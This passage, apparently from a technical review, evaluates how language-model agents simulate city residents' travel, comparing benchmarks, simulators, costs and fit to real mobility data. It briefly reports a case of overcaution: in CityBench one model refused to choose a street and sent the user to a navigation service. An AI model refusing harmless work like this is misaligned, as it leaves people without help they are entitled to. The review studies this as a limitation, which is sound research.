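Members of the same Tsinghua group have since published the measurements that the preprint lacked. Feng, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *CityBench*, tested 30 models on eight tasks in 13 cities. The results for five of the tasks show how uneven the models' abilities were:

| Task | Best language model | Specialised method |
|---|---|---|
| Naming the city in a street photograph (share correct) | 0.86 (GPT-4o) | 0.34 (GeoCLIP) |
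| Answering questions about a city's roads, landmarks and districts (share correct) | 0.40 (GPT-4 Turbo) | none tested |
| Predicting a person's next location (share correct) | 0.16 (Llama 3 70B, InternVL2-40B) | 0.11 (LSTPM) |
| Estimating population density from a satellite image (error, lower is better) | 2.32 (GPT-4o) | 1.97 (RemoteCLIP) |
| Setting traffic signals (queue length, lower is better) | 52.5 (InternVL2-40B) | 36.9 (Max-Pressure) |

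The models did well on tasks where general knowledge helps and badly on tasks where the answer is a quantity. On traffic signals, the best model left queues about 42 per cent longer than Max-Pressure, a simple control rule, though it beat signals on a fixed timetable. Simulated residents don't set traffic signals, so the row on next locations is the most relevant to a generative core. There the best models beat a neural network designed for the task but were still wrong five times out of six. These errors need not ruin a simulation, because errors about individuals can cancel out across a population, but they will not cancel if the model errs in the same direction for everyone.

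Some models failed to play the role of a resident. When asked to pick the next street, one model refused and told the user to try a navigation service. Others replied in the wrong format, which was the most common error. A simulator needs a rule for replacing such replies, and what the resident does then depends on that rule.

The same group reused the name CityGPT for a different model. In *CityGPT*, Feng, Guo and colleagues (2024) trained small open models on simulated walks, in which a program follows a route through a city map and records what lies along it. They added worked examples of spatial reasoning, such as summing the stretches walked in each direction to find where a destination lies. On multiple-choice questions about direction and distance in Beijing, the training raised Qwen2.5-7B's score from 0.16 to 0.55. Llama 3.1 405B, a general model more than fifty times as large, scored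 0.41.

The way the map was presented mattered a great deal. Simply rewriting map records as conversations lowered the spatial score of another small model, Llama 3 8B, from 0.29 to 0.19, while the simulated walks and worked examples raised it to 0.71. The original CityGPT also learned from raw map records, but by a different training method, so this result raises doubts about its design but does not test it.

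After training on Beijing alone, Llama 3 8B improved from 0.20 to 0.60 on London questions that supplied no map information. Feng and colleagues take this as evidence that the model learned spatial skills that carry over between cities. But no such skill can reveal where two London streets lie if the question doesn't include their locations. The model may have learned patterns in the wording of the benchmark's questions and wrong answers, in which case some of the gain in Beijing has the same source.

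Training on the city also helped less with imitating residents than with answering questions. In a Beijing district, a third small model scored 0.25 before training and 0.52 after on choosing a person's next location from a list. When the model generated whole trajectories, training narrowed the gap between the generated and real distributions of travel distance only from 0.42 to 0.38, on a measure where zero means they are identical.

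*USTBench* (Lai, Ning and colleagues, 2025), from a separate group in Guangzhou, tests the steps that lead to an answer. It put 62,466 questions about understanding a situation, forecasting, planning and learning from feedback to thirteen models. The models were good at understanding and forecasting but struggled with long-range planning and with using feedback. In the feedback questions, a model is told that its forecast was wrong, or that its plan made facilities 12 per cent harder to reach, and has to reconsider. This weakness matters for simulated residents, who are supposed to notice that they arrived late and leave earlier the next day. Models that write out long reasoning before answering were not consistently better. DeepSeek-R1, one such model, did slightly worse than the ordinary Llama 3.3 at predicting congestion.

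Today's models are much stronger than these, but recent tests find a similar pattern. In *UrbanGround*'s full-scale Hong Kong, models could usually recognise what they saw and reason over short distances, but *UrbanGround* describes their orientation and their movement around pedestrians as unreliable. *AgenticCity-Bench* (October 2026) evaluated agents on 1,000 cases and found a gap between understanding and action, insufficient domain knowledge and improper tool use.

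Developers now train city models on outcomes as well as facts. *CityPlanner* (2026) describes an agent that submits spatial plans to a program that checks and scores them, and learns from the scores. This works because plans have measurable requirements. Nobody can score a resident's Saturday in the same way, and rewarding efficient Saturdays would train the agent to behave less like real people.

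### Knowing the city or knowing the textbook

The benchmarks mostly ask for single answers. In *LLMs Capture Urban Science but Oversimplify Complexity*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2025) tested models' overall understanding of cities by having them invent cities. Their framework, AI4US, covers five models, which are versions of ChatGPT, DeepSeek, Claude, Gemini and ChatGLM. The models write data directly, with no agents or simulator, so the study tests the knowledge that a generative core would draw on, not the behaviour of a simulated population.

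One prompt asked for 100 cities in a country, with each city's population, total road length and economic output. The team checked the results against the urban scaling law:

Y = a × N^β

Here N is a city's population, Y is its output or its road length, a is a constant, and β determines how fast Y grows with N. Studies of real cities put β at about 1.15 for economic output and 0.85 for infrastructure. Doubling the population therefore multiplies output by about 2.2 and road length by about 1.8, so larger cities produce more and need less road per person.

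Another prompt asked for 100 rings around a city centre, with the population density and built-up share of each. Theory predicts that both fall with distance from the centre, a pattern called *distance decay*. The built-up share should follow a curve that starts high, drops steeply and levels off.

The team measured the match with R², the share of the variation in the data that a fitted curve accounts for. An R² of 1 means every point lies on the curve. The averages are 0.804 for scaling and 0.988 for distance decay in the abstract, but 0.679 and 0.969 in the results section. By either set of figures, the invented cities follow distance decay almost perfectly and scaling less closely.

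A fitted law can have a high R² and still be wrong, because R² measures how closely the points follow the curve, not whether its slope is right. Of the five models, only GPT-4o produced cities where road length grew more slowly than population, as it does in real cities and as one of the best-known regularities in urban science predicts.

The third theory is Jane Jacobs's account of urban vitality, which attributes lively districts to dense population, mixed uses, short blocks and some old buildings. The models invented 100 blocks, describing each by these features and its building height. Then, in the role of a resident, they rated how liveable each block was. GPT-4o's ratings agreed best with the theory, and the models departed from it most on the share of old buildings. Since the same model invented and rated the blocks, agreement shows that its ratings fit Jacobs's ideas but is not evidence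 that residents of such blocks would agree.

The models did less well when compared with real data. The team took population, road length and output for 685 Chinese municipal areas and repeatedly drew samples of 100. The models' raw numbers were off by orders of magnitude, so the team compared only the shapes of the distributions. They sorted the values into 15 bins and measured how much the ranges of real and generated shares overlapped in each bin. The average overlap was 28.6 per cent.

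The invented cities were also too alike. Zhang and colleagues used a standard measure of the difference between two distributions and found that two real samples differed from each other more than twice as much as two generated ones did. Real samples also differed from each other about 15 per cent more than they differed from the generated samples. This is because the generated samples cluster near the middle of the varied real ones, so the 15 per cent figure is not evidence of success. The researchers link the lack of variety partly to group flattening, the tendency of a model to make members of a social group more alike than they are.

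Naming a country in the prompt made the results more accurate but less varied. Adding "China" raised the overlap with Chinese data by 38.6 per cent in relative terms, to roughly 40 per cent. It also narrowed the spread of differences between generated samples by 38 per cent, and in 24 of 100 trials GPT-4o replied that it could not supply current figures. Adding "the United States of America" also raised the overlap with the Chinese data, by 11 per cent, and narrowed the spread by 54 per cent. Because naming the wrong country also increased the overlap, knowledge of China cannot explain all of the gain from adding "China". Zhang and colleagues suggest that a country's name leads the model to reproduce examples memorised from its training text.

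The near-perfect fit to distance decay probably has a similar explanation. Textbooks and papers often describe the curve, and a model trained on them can produce points along it without any information about a particular place. Zhang and colleagues observed that the generated values tended to lie on a smooth theoretical curve. Some fits were better than those for real cities, which is suspicious because real cities have parks in the middle and factories at the edge. Two further checks are consistent with this explanation. Naming a specific city barely changed the curve, and naming later decades did not reliably make the invented city denser, although real cities filled in over that time.

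This weakens one of UGI's tests. At Level 3, a simulated society succeeds if its results "meet the general law in the field" and certain other measures. A language model that learned the law from its training text might steer agents towards it, and the simulation would pass without representing the city. The risk is smaller than in AI4US, because density in a simulator would come from thousands of trips rather than one written table. Still, a better test would use facts that depart from the law, such as a district that is much emptier than its distance from the centre predicts, because planning offices usually need to know about those departures.

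### Places that models know badly

A model also knows some cities better than others. In CityBench, most models that could interpret images located photographs well in major international cities and poorly in less well-known ones, such as Cape Town and Nairobi. Feng and colleagues counted the web pages about each city available through Google and Wikipedia and found that the models tended to do worse on cities with fewer pages, though they call this evidence preliminary. Recognising a street from a photograph is a different skill from knowing how its residents live, but both probably depend on how much people have written and posted about the place.

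A language model may also locate a famous city accurately but not the individual places within it. In earlier work that *CityGPT* cites, a method that extracted coordinates from a language model was more than 70 per cent accurate for cities in the United States but less than 30 per cent accurate for individual places in New York.

A language model simulating a resident of Nairobi will probably produce a fluent account of a generic life. The agent might commute by a bus that runs to a timetable, because most commuters in the training text do. Face validity is least reliable as a check when readers know as little about the city as the model does, because they would notice nothing odd.

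A planning office can supply local facts in the prompt or train the model further on local records, as Xu and colleagues did. But records are often scarce in the places where the model most needs correcting. CityBench's data include more than a million check-ins at venues in Tokyo, about 26,000 in Nairobi and fewer than 12,000 in Cape Town. A city like Nairobi would probably have to collect new travel surveys before it could correct its simulated residents, which were meant partly to replace such surveys.

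## How agents choose trips and how the trips compare with real ones

Xu and colleagues present UGI's simulated travel as a "high-quality and efficient alternative" to the household travel survey. Interviewers for these surveys ask a sample of residents to list every trip they made, with its start, end, time, purpose and means of transport. Planners scale the answers up to the whole city to decide where a bus line should run and how many buses it needs at eight in the morning. A simulator can replace the survey only if its trips match real ones in distance, origin, destination and time. The UGI preprint describes an agent designed for this but doesn't compare its trips with real ones. Those comparisons come from later platforms, mainly AgentSociety and CitySim.

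### From hunger to a restaurant

AgentSociety starts each trip from a need. Its agents need food, rest, safety and company, and the software keeps a score for each. A score falls over time and rises when the agent acts to meet that need. In CitySim, Bougie and Watanabe's extension of AgentSociety, scores run from 0 to 1, and an agent whose food score drops to 0.3 may abandon its current plan in order to eat.

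When a need becomes pressing, the language model plans a response, such as going out for lunch. Piao and colleagues then break the trip into four steps:

1. The software extracts an intention from the plan, in this case to go and eat.
2. The model picks a type of place that would serve the intention, such as a restaurant.
3. The model sets a search radius, taking into account the agent's age and energy, the weather and the traffic. Heavy rain might cut the radius to 1 km or keep the agent at home.
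4. A formula picks one place within the radius.

The formula is a *gravity model*, which makes a place more likely to attract a trip if it has more to offer and less likely if it is farther away. Santos and colleagues report the version that the software uses:

weight = density / distance²

Density is how closely packed the mapped places are at that distance from the agent. The software divides each place's weight by the total weight to get its probability. Suppose an agent is choosing among three restaurants at 1, 2 and 4 km, with the same density around each. The weights are 1, 1/4 and 1/16, so the agent chooses the nearest about 76 per cent of the time, the middle one 19 per cent and the farthest 5 per cent. If the area around the farthest restaurant were sixteen times as dense, the agent would be as likely to choose that restaurant as the nearest.

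The formula saves a great deal of computing because the language model doesn't have to compare thousands of restaurants. The model chooses only the type of place and the radius, and the formula picks the restaurant.

The radius matters more than the example suggests, because a real city has many more places at 4 km than at 1 km. If places lie evenly across the city, a ring twice as far out contains twice as many places as a ring of the same width closer in. Each place has a quarter of the weight, so the outer ring gets half the total weight. Summed over all the rings, this makes the agent as likely to go somewhere between 4 and 8 km away as somewhere between 1 and 2 km away. With a radius of 8 km, a third of all trips longer than 1 km would go beyond 4 km. A language model that sets the radius too large can therefore produce many long trips, even though the formula favours nearby places.

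Once the software has chosen a destination, the traffic engine moves the agent there by car, bus or taxi, or on foot. The model then updates the agent's mood by rating six emotions from 0 to 10.

### What CitySim and GATSim add

CitySim plans each agent's day before it starts. The model first schedules sleep and work, then fits in meals, hygiene and errands, and leaves the remaining blocks of time empty. When an agent reaches an empty block, the model proposes three activities, predicts how satisfied each would leave the agent and picks the best. It also chooses the vehicle for each trip based on the distance, time of day, weather and the agent's persona.

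CitySim's agents also form opinions about places. After each visit, the model rates the place from 0 to 1 on price, atmosphere, satisfaction and convenience, and the software blends the rating with the agent's earlier belief. With the published settings, an agent that starts neutral at 0.5 and has a lunch rated 0.9 then holds a belief of about 0.72. Later visits change the belief less, because the agent is more certain of it. The belief also drifts 3 per cent of the way back to neutral each day, so after a month without another visit it is about 0.59.

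These beliefs enter CitySim's own gravity formula:

weight = belief / distance^(1 + 2 × (belief − 0.5))

(The published version adds a tiny constant to the belief.) The exponent on distance is 1 for a neutral place, compared with 2 in AgentSociety, so distance deters agents less. Three neutral restaurants at 1, 2 and 4 km would get 57, 29 and 14 per cent of the trips.

The formula also makes an agent's favourite places lose weight fastest as distance grows, because a higher belief raises the exponent as well as the top of the fraction. At 4 km, a neutral place has a weight of 0.125, while a place the agent rates at 0.9 has only about 0.07. Beyond a short distance, the formula therefore favours neutral places over highly valued ones, although Santos and colleagues, who programmed the same formula, describe it as letting highly valued places attract longer trips. Unless CitySim's private code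 differs from the paper, its agents are more likely to choose a distant café they find mediocre than an equally distant one they love.

GATSim, from Tongji University in Shanghai, focuses on how agents learn from experience. Its prototype has only 13 destinations, so the language model can choose one directly, without a gravity formula. Agents plan each day in the morning, sometimes after talking to family members about who will collect a child from school. They can revise the plan at set moments, such as while waiting at a junction or a metro stop. In one example, an agent waits nine minutes for the metro on the way to work, concludes that the line may be unreliable that day and changes the departure time for a lunchtime museum visit. In the evening, the model turns the day's events into general lessons, which it uses in later plans. If an agent fails to get home by the end of the day, the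 software teleports it there and prompts the model to analyse what went wrong.

Some of these reflections have no basis in the simulation. On the first simulated day, one agent complained that an avenue it had never used had been "consistently congested". Other agents planned lunch for seven in the evening or allowed too little time to get back from a museum. Agents also hardly ever turned down a suggestion from family or friends, which *GATSim* attributes to the training of language models as helpful assistants. A simulated city whose residents accept almost every invitation will probably have too many leisure trips.

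### How the developers tested their own simulators

Bougie and Watanabe used CitySim to simulate 1,000 residents of the Tokyo area. For one of several comparisons with real data, they ran the agents for two months and checked how much of the day each age group spent on work, housework, commuting and other activities against Japan's 2021 time-use survey. The shares matched closely, but this is weak evidence about travel. An agent can spend the right amount of time commuting and still go to the wrong place, and CitySim schedules sleep and work first, so the largest shares of the day are partly built in.

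The comparison of trips per hour is more relevant. CitySim reproduced the commuting peaks and weekend leisure travel in a private dataset better than AgentSociety and other rivals did. The CitySim team also compared simulated crowds in Shibuya, a busy shopping district, with smartphone location data. The simulation correctly put the densest crowds around the stations and main shopping streets, but it put too few people in the small streets. When the team used the agents to predict which places would be popular, they favoured well-known brands too much. The team checked these predictions against Google Maps ratings, which are at best an indirect guide to visitor numbers.

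To test realism more generally, Bougie and Watanabe had GPT-4o read pairs of daily routines and pick the more human-like one. It picked CitySim's routines most often. However, CitySim's agents run on GPT-4o-mini, and the researchers acknowledge that language models tend to favour text in their own style.

*GATSim* describes a similar contest, in which five volunteers each played an agent in ten travel situations and a language model judged whether the volunteer's or the agent's response was more realistic. The agents won 23 cases, the volunteers won 20, and 7 were ties, so there was no clear difference. The volunteers struggled to absorb the long descriptions of their characters, so the results depended on careful reading as well as realism. A volunteer playing a commuter also may not behave as a real commuter would.

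GATSim's other experiments used 70 agents on a small invented network, where each road holds only two vehicles at a time. On the first Monday, only seven agents reached work on time at eight o'clock. Over the next two days the agents left earlier and the morning peak spread out, as one would expect of real commuters, though any program that makes late agents leave earlier would probably show the same. In another run, the team halved one road's capacity for an hour on a Tuesday morning, and almost no agents used that road in the morning peak on Wednesday or Thursday. *GATSim* interprets this as realistic caution after a bad experience, but also lists excessive responsiveness to events among the language model's faults. *GATSim* concedes that its tests did not directly compare the agents' trips with real travel, and without data on real drivers, nobody can tell whether the agents were being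 realistic or overreacting.

Such studies are hard to compare because each uses its own tests. The review *LLMs for Human Mobility* (2026) notes that they often report different subsets of the available measures and calls for a common set.

### Regularities in real travel

A common test could use mobility laws, which are statistical regularities that decades of research have found in the movement of large populations. Santos and colleagues review several of these laws.

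The best known concerns trip length. In 2008 Marta González and colleagues used records from more than 100,000 mobile phones to show that the probability of a trip of d kilometres is roughly proportional to

(d + 1.5)^(−1.75) × e^(−d/400)

The first factor makes long trips rarer than short ones, and the second makes trips of several hundred kilometres rarer still. Under this formula, a trip of about 10 km is roughly one-fifteenth as likely as one of about 1 km.

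González and colleagues also found that each person mostly stays within a limited territory. Researchers measure the size of this territory with the *radius of gyration*, the root-mean-square distance of the places someone visits from the centre of those places (*Bridging Individual and Collective Realism in LLM-Based Human Mobility Simulation*, 2026). Someone who splits their time equally between a home and an office 10 km apart has a radius of 5 km.

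Other laws describe habits:

- The number of people who visit a place falls with the square of distance times frequency. Visitors who live 10 km away and come once a month are about as common, per square kilometre of the area they come from, as visitors who live 5 km away and come twice.
- A small set of daily patterns, or *motifs*, covers up to 90 per cent of weekdays. A motif is the shape of a day's travel, such as home to work and back, or home to work to a shop and home again.
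- People differ in how much they explore. Some keep trying new places, some nearly always return to familiar ones, and the rest fall in between.

A simulator can follow these laws and still be wrong about a particular city, because the laws describe the general pattern of travel. Two cities can both have many short trips and few long ones while their average trip lengths differ by 10 km. AgentSociety's gravity formula also makes agents less likely to choose distant places, so some decline in trips with distance is close to guaranteed.

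### A test against travel in Paris and Shanghai

Santos and colleagues therefore compared AgentSociety and CitySim with both the laws and the recorded movements of real people. In the Paris region, 3,337 residents carried GPS recorders for seven days and confirmed the purposes of their trips. The Shanghai data came from the mobile-phone records of 58,502 people over ten days. These records were accurate to about 200 metres and did not include trip purposes.

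The researchers selected about 500 people with a stable home and workplace from each dataset and used those locations as starting points for the same number of simulated agents. They ran each simulator three times per city with the language model Qwen-2.5-32B. In Shanghai they also drew a *reference sample* of 500 other real people to show how much two real groups differ by chance. The Paris data had too few suitable people left for a reference sample.

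They used three main measures of similarity.

The *Wasserstein distance* compares two sets of numbers, such as trip lengths. If the sets are the same size, one can sort each from shortest to longest, pair the values in order and average the differences. If the real trips are 1, 2 and 9 km and the simulated ones are 1, 4 and 13 km, the differences are 0, 2 and 4 km, so the distance is 2 km, in the same units as the data.

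The *Jensen-Shannon divergence* compares two sets of shares, such as the percentages of visits to homes, offices and shops. It is 0 when the shares are identical and, on the usual scale, 1 when they don't overlap at all. Noticeable differences can still produce small values. A 50–50 split scores about 0.007 against a 60–40 split, and about 0.07 against an 80–20 split.

The *common part of commuters* is the share of trips that two *origin-destination matrices* have in common, where each matrix is a table of how many trips go from each zone to each other zone. If 100 real people travel from A to B, and 60 simulated people do so while 40 go to C, the score is 0.6.

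Both simulators followed the general mobility laws. Short trips outnumbered long ones, agents stayed within limited territories, and they visited nearby places more often than distant ones. The numbers specific to each city were much worse:

| Difference from the real sample | Paris, AgentSociety | Paris, CitySim | Shanghai, AgentSociety | Shanghai, CitySim | Shanghai, second real sample |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
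| Trip length (km) | 14.83 | 7.53 | 8.73 | 3.97 | 0.48 |
| Radius of gyration (km) | 7.29 | 3.47 | 4.30 | 4.86 | 1.01 |
| Trip duration (minutes) | 24.4 | 24.3 | 9.3 | 19.3 | 0.3 |
| Length of stay (hours) | 4.0 | 30.2 | 4.8 | 36.4 | 0.3 |
| Shared trips between zones (higher is better) | 0.206 | 0.270 | 0.135 | 0.054 | 0.297 |

The Shanghai rows are the most direct test of the promise to replace travel surveys. A very small survey of 500 real people outside the target group came within half a kilometre of the group's trip lengths. CitySim's error was about eight times as large, and AgentSociety's about eighteen times. A city that could record 500 people for ten days would learn more about trip lengths from them than from either simulator.

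CitySim had smaller errors than AgentSociety on trip length in both cities. Santos and colleagues write that it also had a smaller error on the radius of gyration in Shanghai, but in their own figures its error is slightly larger (4.86 km, against 4.30 km for AgentSociety).

The last row is harder to interpret because even the two real samples shared only 0.297 of their trips on the coarsest grid, whose cells cover about five square kilometres, and only 0.045 on the finest. With 100 zones there are 9,900 possible journeys from one zone to another, so two groups of 500 people will often make different ones by chance. The small sample therefore explains part of the simulators' low scores, and the Paris scores have no reference sample for comparison. However, the agents had an advantage because they were given the homes and workplaces of the people they were compared with. A program that only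 sent everyone to work and back would have reproduced many of the real journeys. Even so, AgentSociety reached less than half the score of the second real sample in Shanghai, and CitySim less than a fifth.

In Paris, AgentSociety's agents went to roughly the right parts of the region, but activity in a given area often peaked 3 to 12 hours too early or too late. Errors of that size would be serious for anyone setting a bus timetable.

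The agents' activities were more realistic than the places and times at which they did them. In Paris, the purposes of visits in AgentSociety were close to the real ones, with a divergence of 0.03, though the agents made too few visits and too few of those were for shopping. The mix of activities across the whole region at each time of day was even closer to the real mix, with a divergence of 0.01. The agents therefore seem to have kept sensible schedules but followed them in the wrong places.

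The order of activities matched less well, with a divergence of 0.11 for AgentSociety and 0.24 for CitySim. Many real people shop on the way home from work. An agent might make the right number of shopping trips but start them from home, which would put extra cars on the road. Simulated days were also too simple, and most agents just moved back and forth between two places. In Paris, some real people ended the day somewhere other than where they had started.

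The simulators produced a fairly realistic mix of explorers and creatures of habit in Paris, but agents didn't always fall into these groups for realistic reasons. In most runs, a few of the creatures of habit had hardly left home all week. In some Shanghai runs, agents counted as explorers because they kept wandering in search of types of place that didn't exist on the map.

### Why the trips went wrong

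Santos and colleagues trace the errors to several causes, and many of them lie outside the language model.

A software fault in AgentSociety could send a hungry agent to any place on the map, and this fault alone could explain much of the platform's error in trip length.

The Paris map also included many things that nobody travels to. Benches, bicycle racks, waste baskets, recycling points and post boxes made up 57.45 per cent of its 223,149 points of interest, which came from OpenStreetMap. These points can distort the gravity formula too, because it gives more weight to areas with more mapped points, so a park with 200 benches would look like a major attraction. After the team added 178,884 places from another map, Overture, the correlation between the map's density of places and that of the official French inventory of facilities rose from 0.55 to 0.80. The team didn't report rerunning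 the simulators on the better map, so how much it would improve the trips is still unknown.

Travel times were also unrealistic. In AgentSociety's original software, some car trips took a fixed time regardless of the route. If a 30 km drive takes no longer than a 3 km one, an agent that goes too far still arrives on time, so its experience does not discourage it from doing so again. The wrong duration also shifts the timing of everything the agent does afterwards.

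CitySim's results show how richer reasoning can help with one part of travel and harm another. Its agents first choose a neighbourhood and then a place within it, which probably keeps trips shorter. But its better distances may not be due to the extra reasoning, because when Santos and colleagues rebuilt CitySim, they also corrected the fault that let agents pick unrelated places, and they left that fault in AgentSociety. Running AgentSociety with only the repair would separate the effect of the repair from the effect of the reasoning.

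The same elaborate reasoning made timing worse. CitySim's agents have hobbies and long-term goals, so one might look for a bird-spotting site where an AgentSociety agent would look for a park. The map has plenty of parks but few or no bird-spotting sites. Santos and colleagues found that these specific wishes and the longer prompts led to slower decisions, more time at home and fewer trips. Errors in length of stay reached 30 hours in Paris and 36 in Shanghai. The Paris error varied between the three runs by about as much as its average.

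AgentSociety's simpler formula also did better than CitySim's detailed choices at reproducing which areas were busiest and when. A modeller who wants more lifelike residents may therefore have to add more detail to the map first, because agents can only act on specific preferences if the map includes places that match them.

### How far the results apply

CitySim's code is not public, so Santos and colleagues rebuilt it from the published description. They had to guess some details, such as personality traits that Bougie and Watanabe took from questionnaires, and they ran it on Qwen-2.5-32B instead of the original GPT-4o-mini. These differences may explain why the two teams got different results on timing. Bougie and Watanabe found that CitySim matched hourly travel in Tokyo better than AgentSociety did, but in Shanghai the rebuilt version did worse than AgentSociety on trip durations and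 lengths of stay. Outsiders can't resolve the disagreement because the Tokyo data are also private.

The language model, Qwen-2.5-32B, also dates from 2024, and current models are much stronger. A newer model would probably set more sensible search radii and might choose a park when it can't find a bird-spotting site. But it could not remove the benches from the map or correct the travel times, and in AgentSociety the same formula would still determine the final choice of place. The results are therefore better evidence about the design of these two simulators than about what language models can do.

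The team also switched off friendships between agents, which removed one reason to travel and could have made the simulators look worse. They selected only people with a fixed home and workplace, which could have made the simulators look better. In Paris, this left 15 per cent explorers, compared with 27 per cent in the full dataset. Night workers with changing sites, people without jobs and people who split their time between two homes are probably harder to simulate, and planners often know least about how they travel.

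A follow-up paper, *CityBehavEx* (Santos, Viana and Silva, 2026), produced trips much closer to the same data with a *hybrid simulator*, which uses a language model for some decisions and statistical models for the rest. The simulator reduced the error in trip length to 1.32 km in Paris and 2.03 km in Shanghai, partly by estimating the distances between homes and workplaces from those same datasets.

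## Fitting agents to data and running them at city scale

CityBehavEx also cost far less to run because it relied mainly on statistical models. Lower costs make it easier to simulate more residents, and planners learn little about a city of a million people from a simulation of 500.

### What a million prompted residents would cost

Santos and colleagues estimated that a run of their Paris or Shanghai tests, with about 500 residents over seven to ten days, would have cost between $131 and $207 on GPT-4o-mini, or about four to five cents per resident per day. Providers charge by the *token*, a piece of text about as long as a short word. Each simulated resident used roughly 190,000 to 240,000 tokens a day, because the program sends the persona, memories and surroundings again for each decision.

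Simulating a million residents, 2,000 times as many, would cost about $260,000 to $410,000 per run. Comparing two policies with the status quo, and running each case three times to see how much the results vary by chance, would take nine runs and cost $2.3 million to $3.7 million.

Newer models do not necessarily make simulations cheaper. *CityReal* (Bougie, Ye and Watanabe, 2026) priced several simulators on GPT-5.4-mini. AgentSociety and CitySim cost about 33 cents per million tokens, compared with about 20 cents in the earlier estimate. At that price, with the token counts from Paris and Shanghai, a million-resident run would cost roughly $440,000 to $700,000.

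However, Bougie and colleagues counted only 15,000 to 17,000 tokens per resident per day for the same two simulators, which would cut the cost of the run to between $34,000 and $55,000. Each team ran its own version of the software, and the roughly thirteenfold gap between their counts affects the cost much more than the change in price does. A city could measure token use on its own set-up by simulating 100 residents for a day.

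Running time is a problem too. AgentSociety took 78 hours to simulate 500 agents for a week in the tests that Santos and colleagues ran for *CityBehavEx*. At that pace, simulating a million agents for a week would take almost 18 years on the same equipment.

### Sharing prompts between similar agents

Zeng and colleagues designed OpenCity to reduce both the time spent waiting for replies and the number of tokens used. The waiting is easier to reduce. A program that waits for one agent's decision before requesting the next spends over 99 per cent of its time on the network. Sending 50 requests at once shortened one test from 443 seconds to 19, and OpenCity handles thousands at once.

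To save tokens, OpenCity splits each prompt into a fixed part, such as age and occupation, and a changing part, such as memories and location. A language model groups agents with similar profiles and writes one description per group. OpenCity then sends one request per group, containing the description and each member's memories and location, and the model returns a decision for each member.

With 10,000 agents in each of six cities, OpenCity ran on average 635 times as fast as a program that made one call at a time. A simulator that already sends requests in parallel would gain much less. Token use fell by 45.5 per cent. If the bill fell by the same share, a million-resident run at GPT-4o-mini prices would still cost about $140,000 to $225,000. The saving is probably smaller, because grouping mainly shortens the prompts and providers charge more per token for replies.

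Grouping also changes some decisions. The team had 100 agents choose a location 100 times each, with and without grouping, and compared each agent's most frequent choice. On GPT-4o-mini, the two matched in 71 to 86 per cent of cases, depending on the city, while repeated ungrouped runs matched each other in 85 to 92 per cent. The abstract's figure of 96 per cent comes from a two-city test on the more expensive GPT-4o, whereas the main simulations ran on GPT-4o-mini.

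OpenCity takes its agents' homes and profiles from data but does not fit their behaviour to it. Zeng and colleagues compared the agents' movements with records from the six cities and with older models, including *exploration and preferential return*, a formula in which a person sometimes goes somewhere new and otherwise returns to a familiar place, favouring those visited most often. In five of the six cities, the language-model agents' trips between zones overlapped more with the real data than those of any older model, though the margins were often small. In Beijing the agents scored 0.327 on this overlap, against 0.299 for the formula. In London the formula scored higher, at 0.168 against 0.121.

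The agents were less accurate on how widely people range, coming closest to the data in only one of the four cities with suitable records. In Beijing and Sydney, they were clearly less accurate than CoPB, a hybrid that uses a language model to plan activities and a gravity formula to choose places. The exploration formula was also run with standard settings, so a planning office that fitted it to local data would probably close some of the gap on trips between zones.

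### An experiment on segregation

Zeng and colleagues also used OpenCity to study income segregation in the places people visit. They divided residents into four equal income groups and scored each place by its mix of visitors:

segregation = ⅔ × (sum over the four groups of |share of visitors − ¼|)

A café scores 0 if a quarter of its visitors come from each group, and 1 if they all come from a single group. If the shares are 40, 30, 20 and 10 per cent, the score is about 0.27.

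Zeng and colleagues simulated New York and San Francisco twice, once with realistic home locations and once with every income group spread evenly across the neighbourhoods. With the even spread, the average segregation score fell from 0.845 to 0.172 in New York and from 0.665 to 0.232 in San Francisco. The researchers conclude that, within the simulation, where people live is the main cause of the segregation they experience.

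Any model in which people mostly visit places near home would probably produce a fall, and the team does not report running the same experiment with the older formulas. The simulation also kept shops, rents and preferences fixed, although all three would probably change if a city mixed its neighbourhoods. The simulated New York was segregated in largely the wrong places, as its area scores had a correlation of only 0.135 with the real ones. The experiment is therefore better evidence for the direction of the effect than for its size.

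Zeng and colleagues found that their simulation matched New York's segregation more closely as they increased the population from 2,000 to 20,000 agents, and they take this as evidence that social patterns need large populations to emerge. Larger samples also contain less random noise, which would improve the match even if the agents never affected one another.

### Adjusting the instructions until the totals match

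Sharing prompts makes agents cheaper but leaves them with whatever habits the language model supplies. CityReal, from the Woven by Toyota group that built CitySim, adjusts those habits to a target population. The developers do not retrain the language model. A search program adds short written instructions to the agents' prompts, such as a tendency to run errands close to home:

1. The program simulates 500 agents and compares their totals with real ones, such as trip lengths, means of transport and waking times.
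2. A language model reads the differences and proposes a change for one group and one kind of decision, such as shorter trips for retired people.
3. Another call to a language model turns the change into an instruction for each agent in the group. The program rejects instructions with exact times or distances, or with words such as "always", because they would act as fixed rules.
4. The program simulates the agents again, scores the result and chooses which series of changes to extend. After at most 20 rounds, every other agent receives the instructions of the most similar agent among the 500.

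The score is the geometric mean of the remaining errors, each as a share of its starting value, so lower is better. If the changes halve the error in trip length and reduce the error in transport to 80 per cent of its starting value, the score is √(0.5 × 0.8), or about 0.63. The program raises the score if hunger or exhaustion interrupts agents too often, or if the variety of decisions within groups falls by more than 20 per cent. The second penalty limits group flattening, but its baseline is the unadjusted agents, which may already be too alike.

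Bougie and colleagues tested CityReal with 3,000 agents in Tokyo. The instructions reduced the divergence from Japan's time-use survey from 0.066 to 0.0016, and the divergence in means of transport from 0.058 to 0.0021. The search had a one-time cost of about $248, and the simulation cost $6.76 per 1,000 agents per day. But the researchers describe these measures as calibrated targets, so the close match mainly shows that the search worked. They report no test on another city or a later year. The results for the 2,500 agents outside the search show only that the instructions carry over to similar agents.

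In a separate test, the agents answered a well-being questionnaire that 1,200 real people had completed. On a scale where 1 is perfect, CityReal scored 0.43 at predicting people's answers and CitySim scored 0.38. XGBoost, a standard statistical method trained on people's real activities and locations, scored 0.45. Bougie and colleagues did not compare CityReal's trips with those of a conventional mobility model.

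They also had GPT-5 rate how human the agents' daily activities looked. Agents without the instructions scored 4.43 out of 5 and agents with them scored 4.56, although the error in time use was about forty times as large without the instructions. A plausibility check would barely have revealed this difference in time use, which matters most to a planning office.

### Using the language model before the run

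CityReal still calls the language model throughout each simulated day. Another way to save money is to call the model less, though this usually involves a trade-off. Ye and colleagues designed MobileCity because earlier simulators needed too much computing power, but according to Li and colleagues, it is efficient partly because it switches off its language-model components in large runs.

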